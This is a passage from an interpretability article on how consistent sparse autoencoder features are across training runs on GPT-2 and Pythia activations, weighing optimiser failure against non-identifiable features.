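The results for data and seeds mostly fit the second explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable share on GPT-2 levelled off at about 8 per cent with longer training, and Paulo and Belrose's unmatched share also seemed to be levelling off above zero as they added seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that broad groups of related latents may be more consistent than individual ones. But about half of the latents in the standard GPT-2 SAEs returned in nearly every run, so the choice of dictionary is far from arbitrary.

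Learned features can be persistently unstable even when the underlying features are real. In one test, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 with almost every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, ICA cannot identify a pair of Gaussian sources even though both exist.

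The results of enlarging the dictionary depend on the training objective. Peng and colleagues found persistent latents, which support a definite set of features, in SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. Under the absolute-value penalty, splitting could continue whether or not the network has a definite set of features, so it is little evidence either way. This penalty favours atoms that point straight at data points, as the diagonal atom did. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary can grow without limit, every distinct direction in the data eventually gets its own atom. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes data for which 1,000 randomly constructed latents give a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two.

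The results of improving inference are the hardest to interpret. Nelson and colleagues tested their modified SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 planted features and on real activations. On the artificial data, the average similarity between atoms from different runs rose from 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.999 for the version with the five-step encoder. On Pythia 160M, that version was slightly less consistent across runs than the ordinary SAE, although its reconstruction error was lower.

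We would expect this if Pythia had no single set of features. Nelson and colleagues instead attribute it to the optimiser, which is also plausible because real activations are probably harder to decompose than their artificial data. When they planted features with clustered directions, the similarity reached only 0.93, even with the five-step encoder.

Comparing the final losses of many runs could help decide between the explanations. If the optimiser is the problem, some dictionary should have a clearly lower loss than the others, and better optimisers should converge on it. If very different dictionaries have equally low losses, the objective does not distinguish between them. There could still be definite features that minimising the objective cannot identify, like those in the planted plane. Zhou and Klindt suggest that whether a true sparse process generates real data may be a philosophical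 question that neither more data nor more theory can settle.
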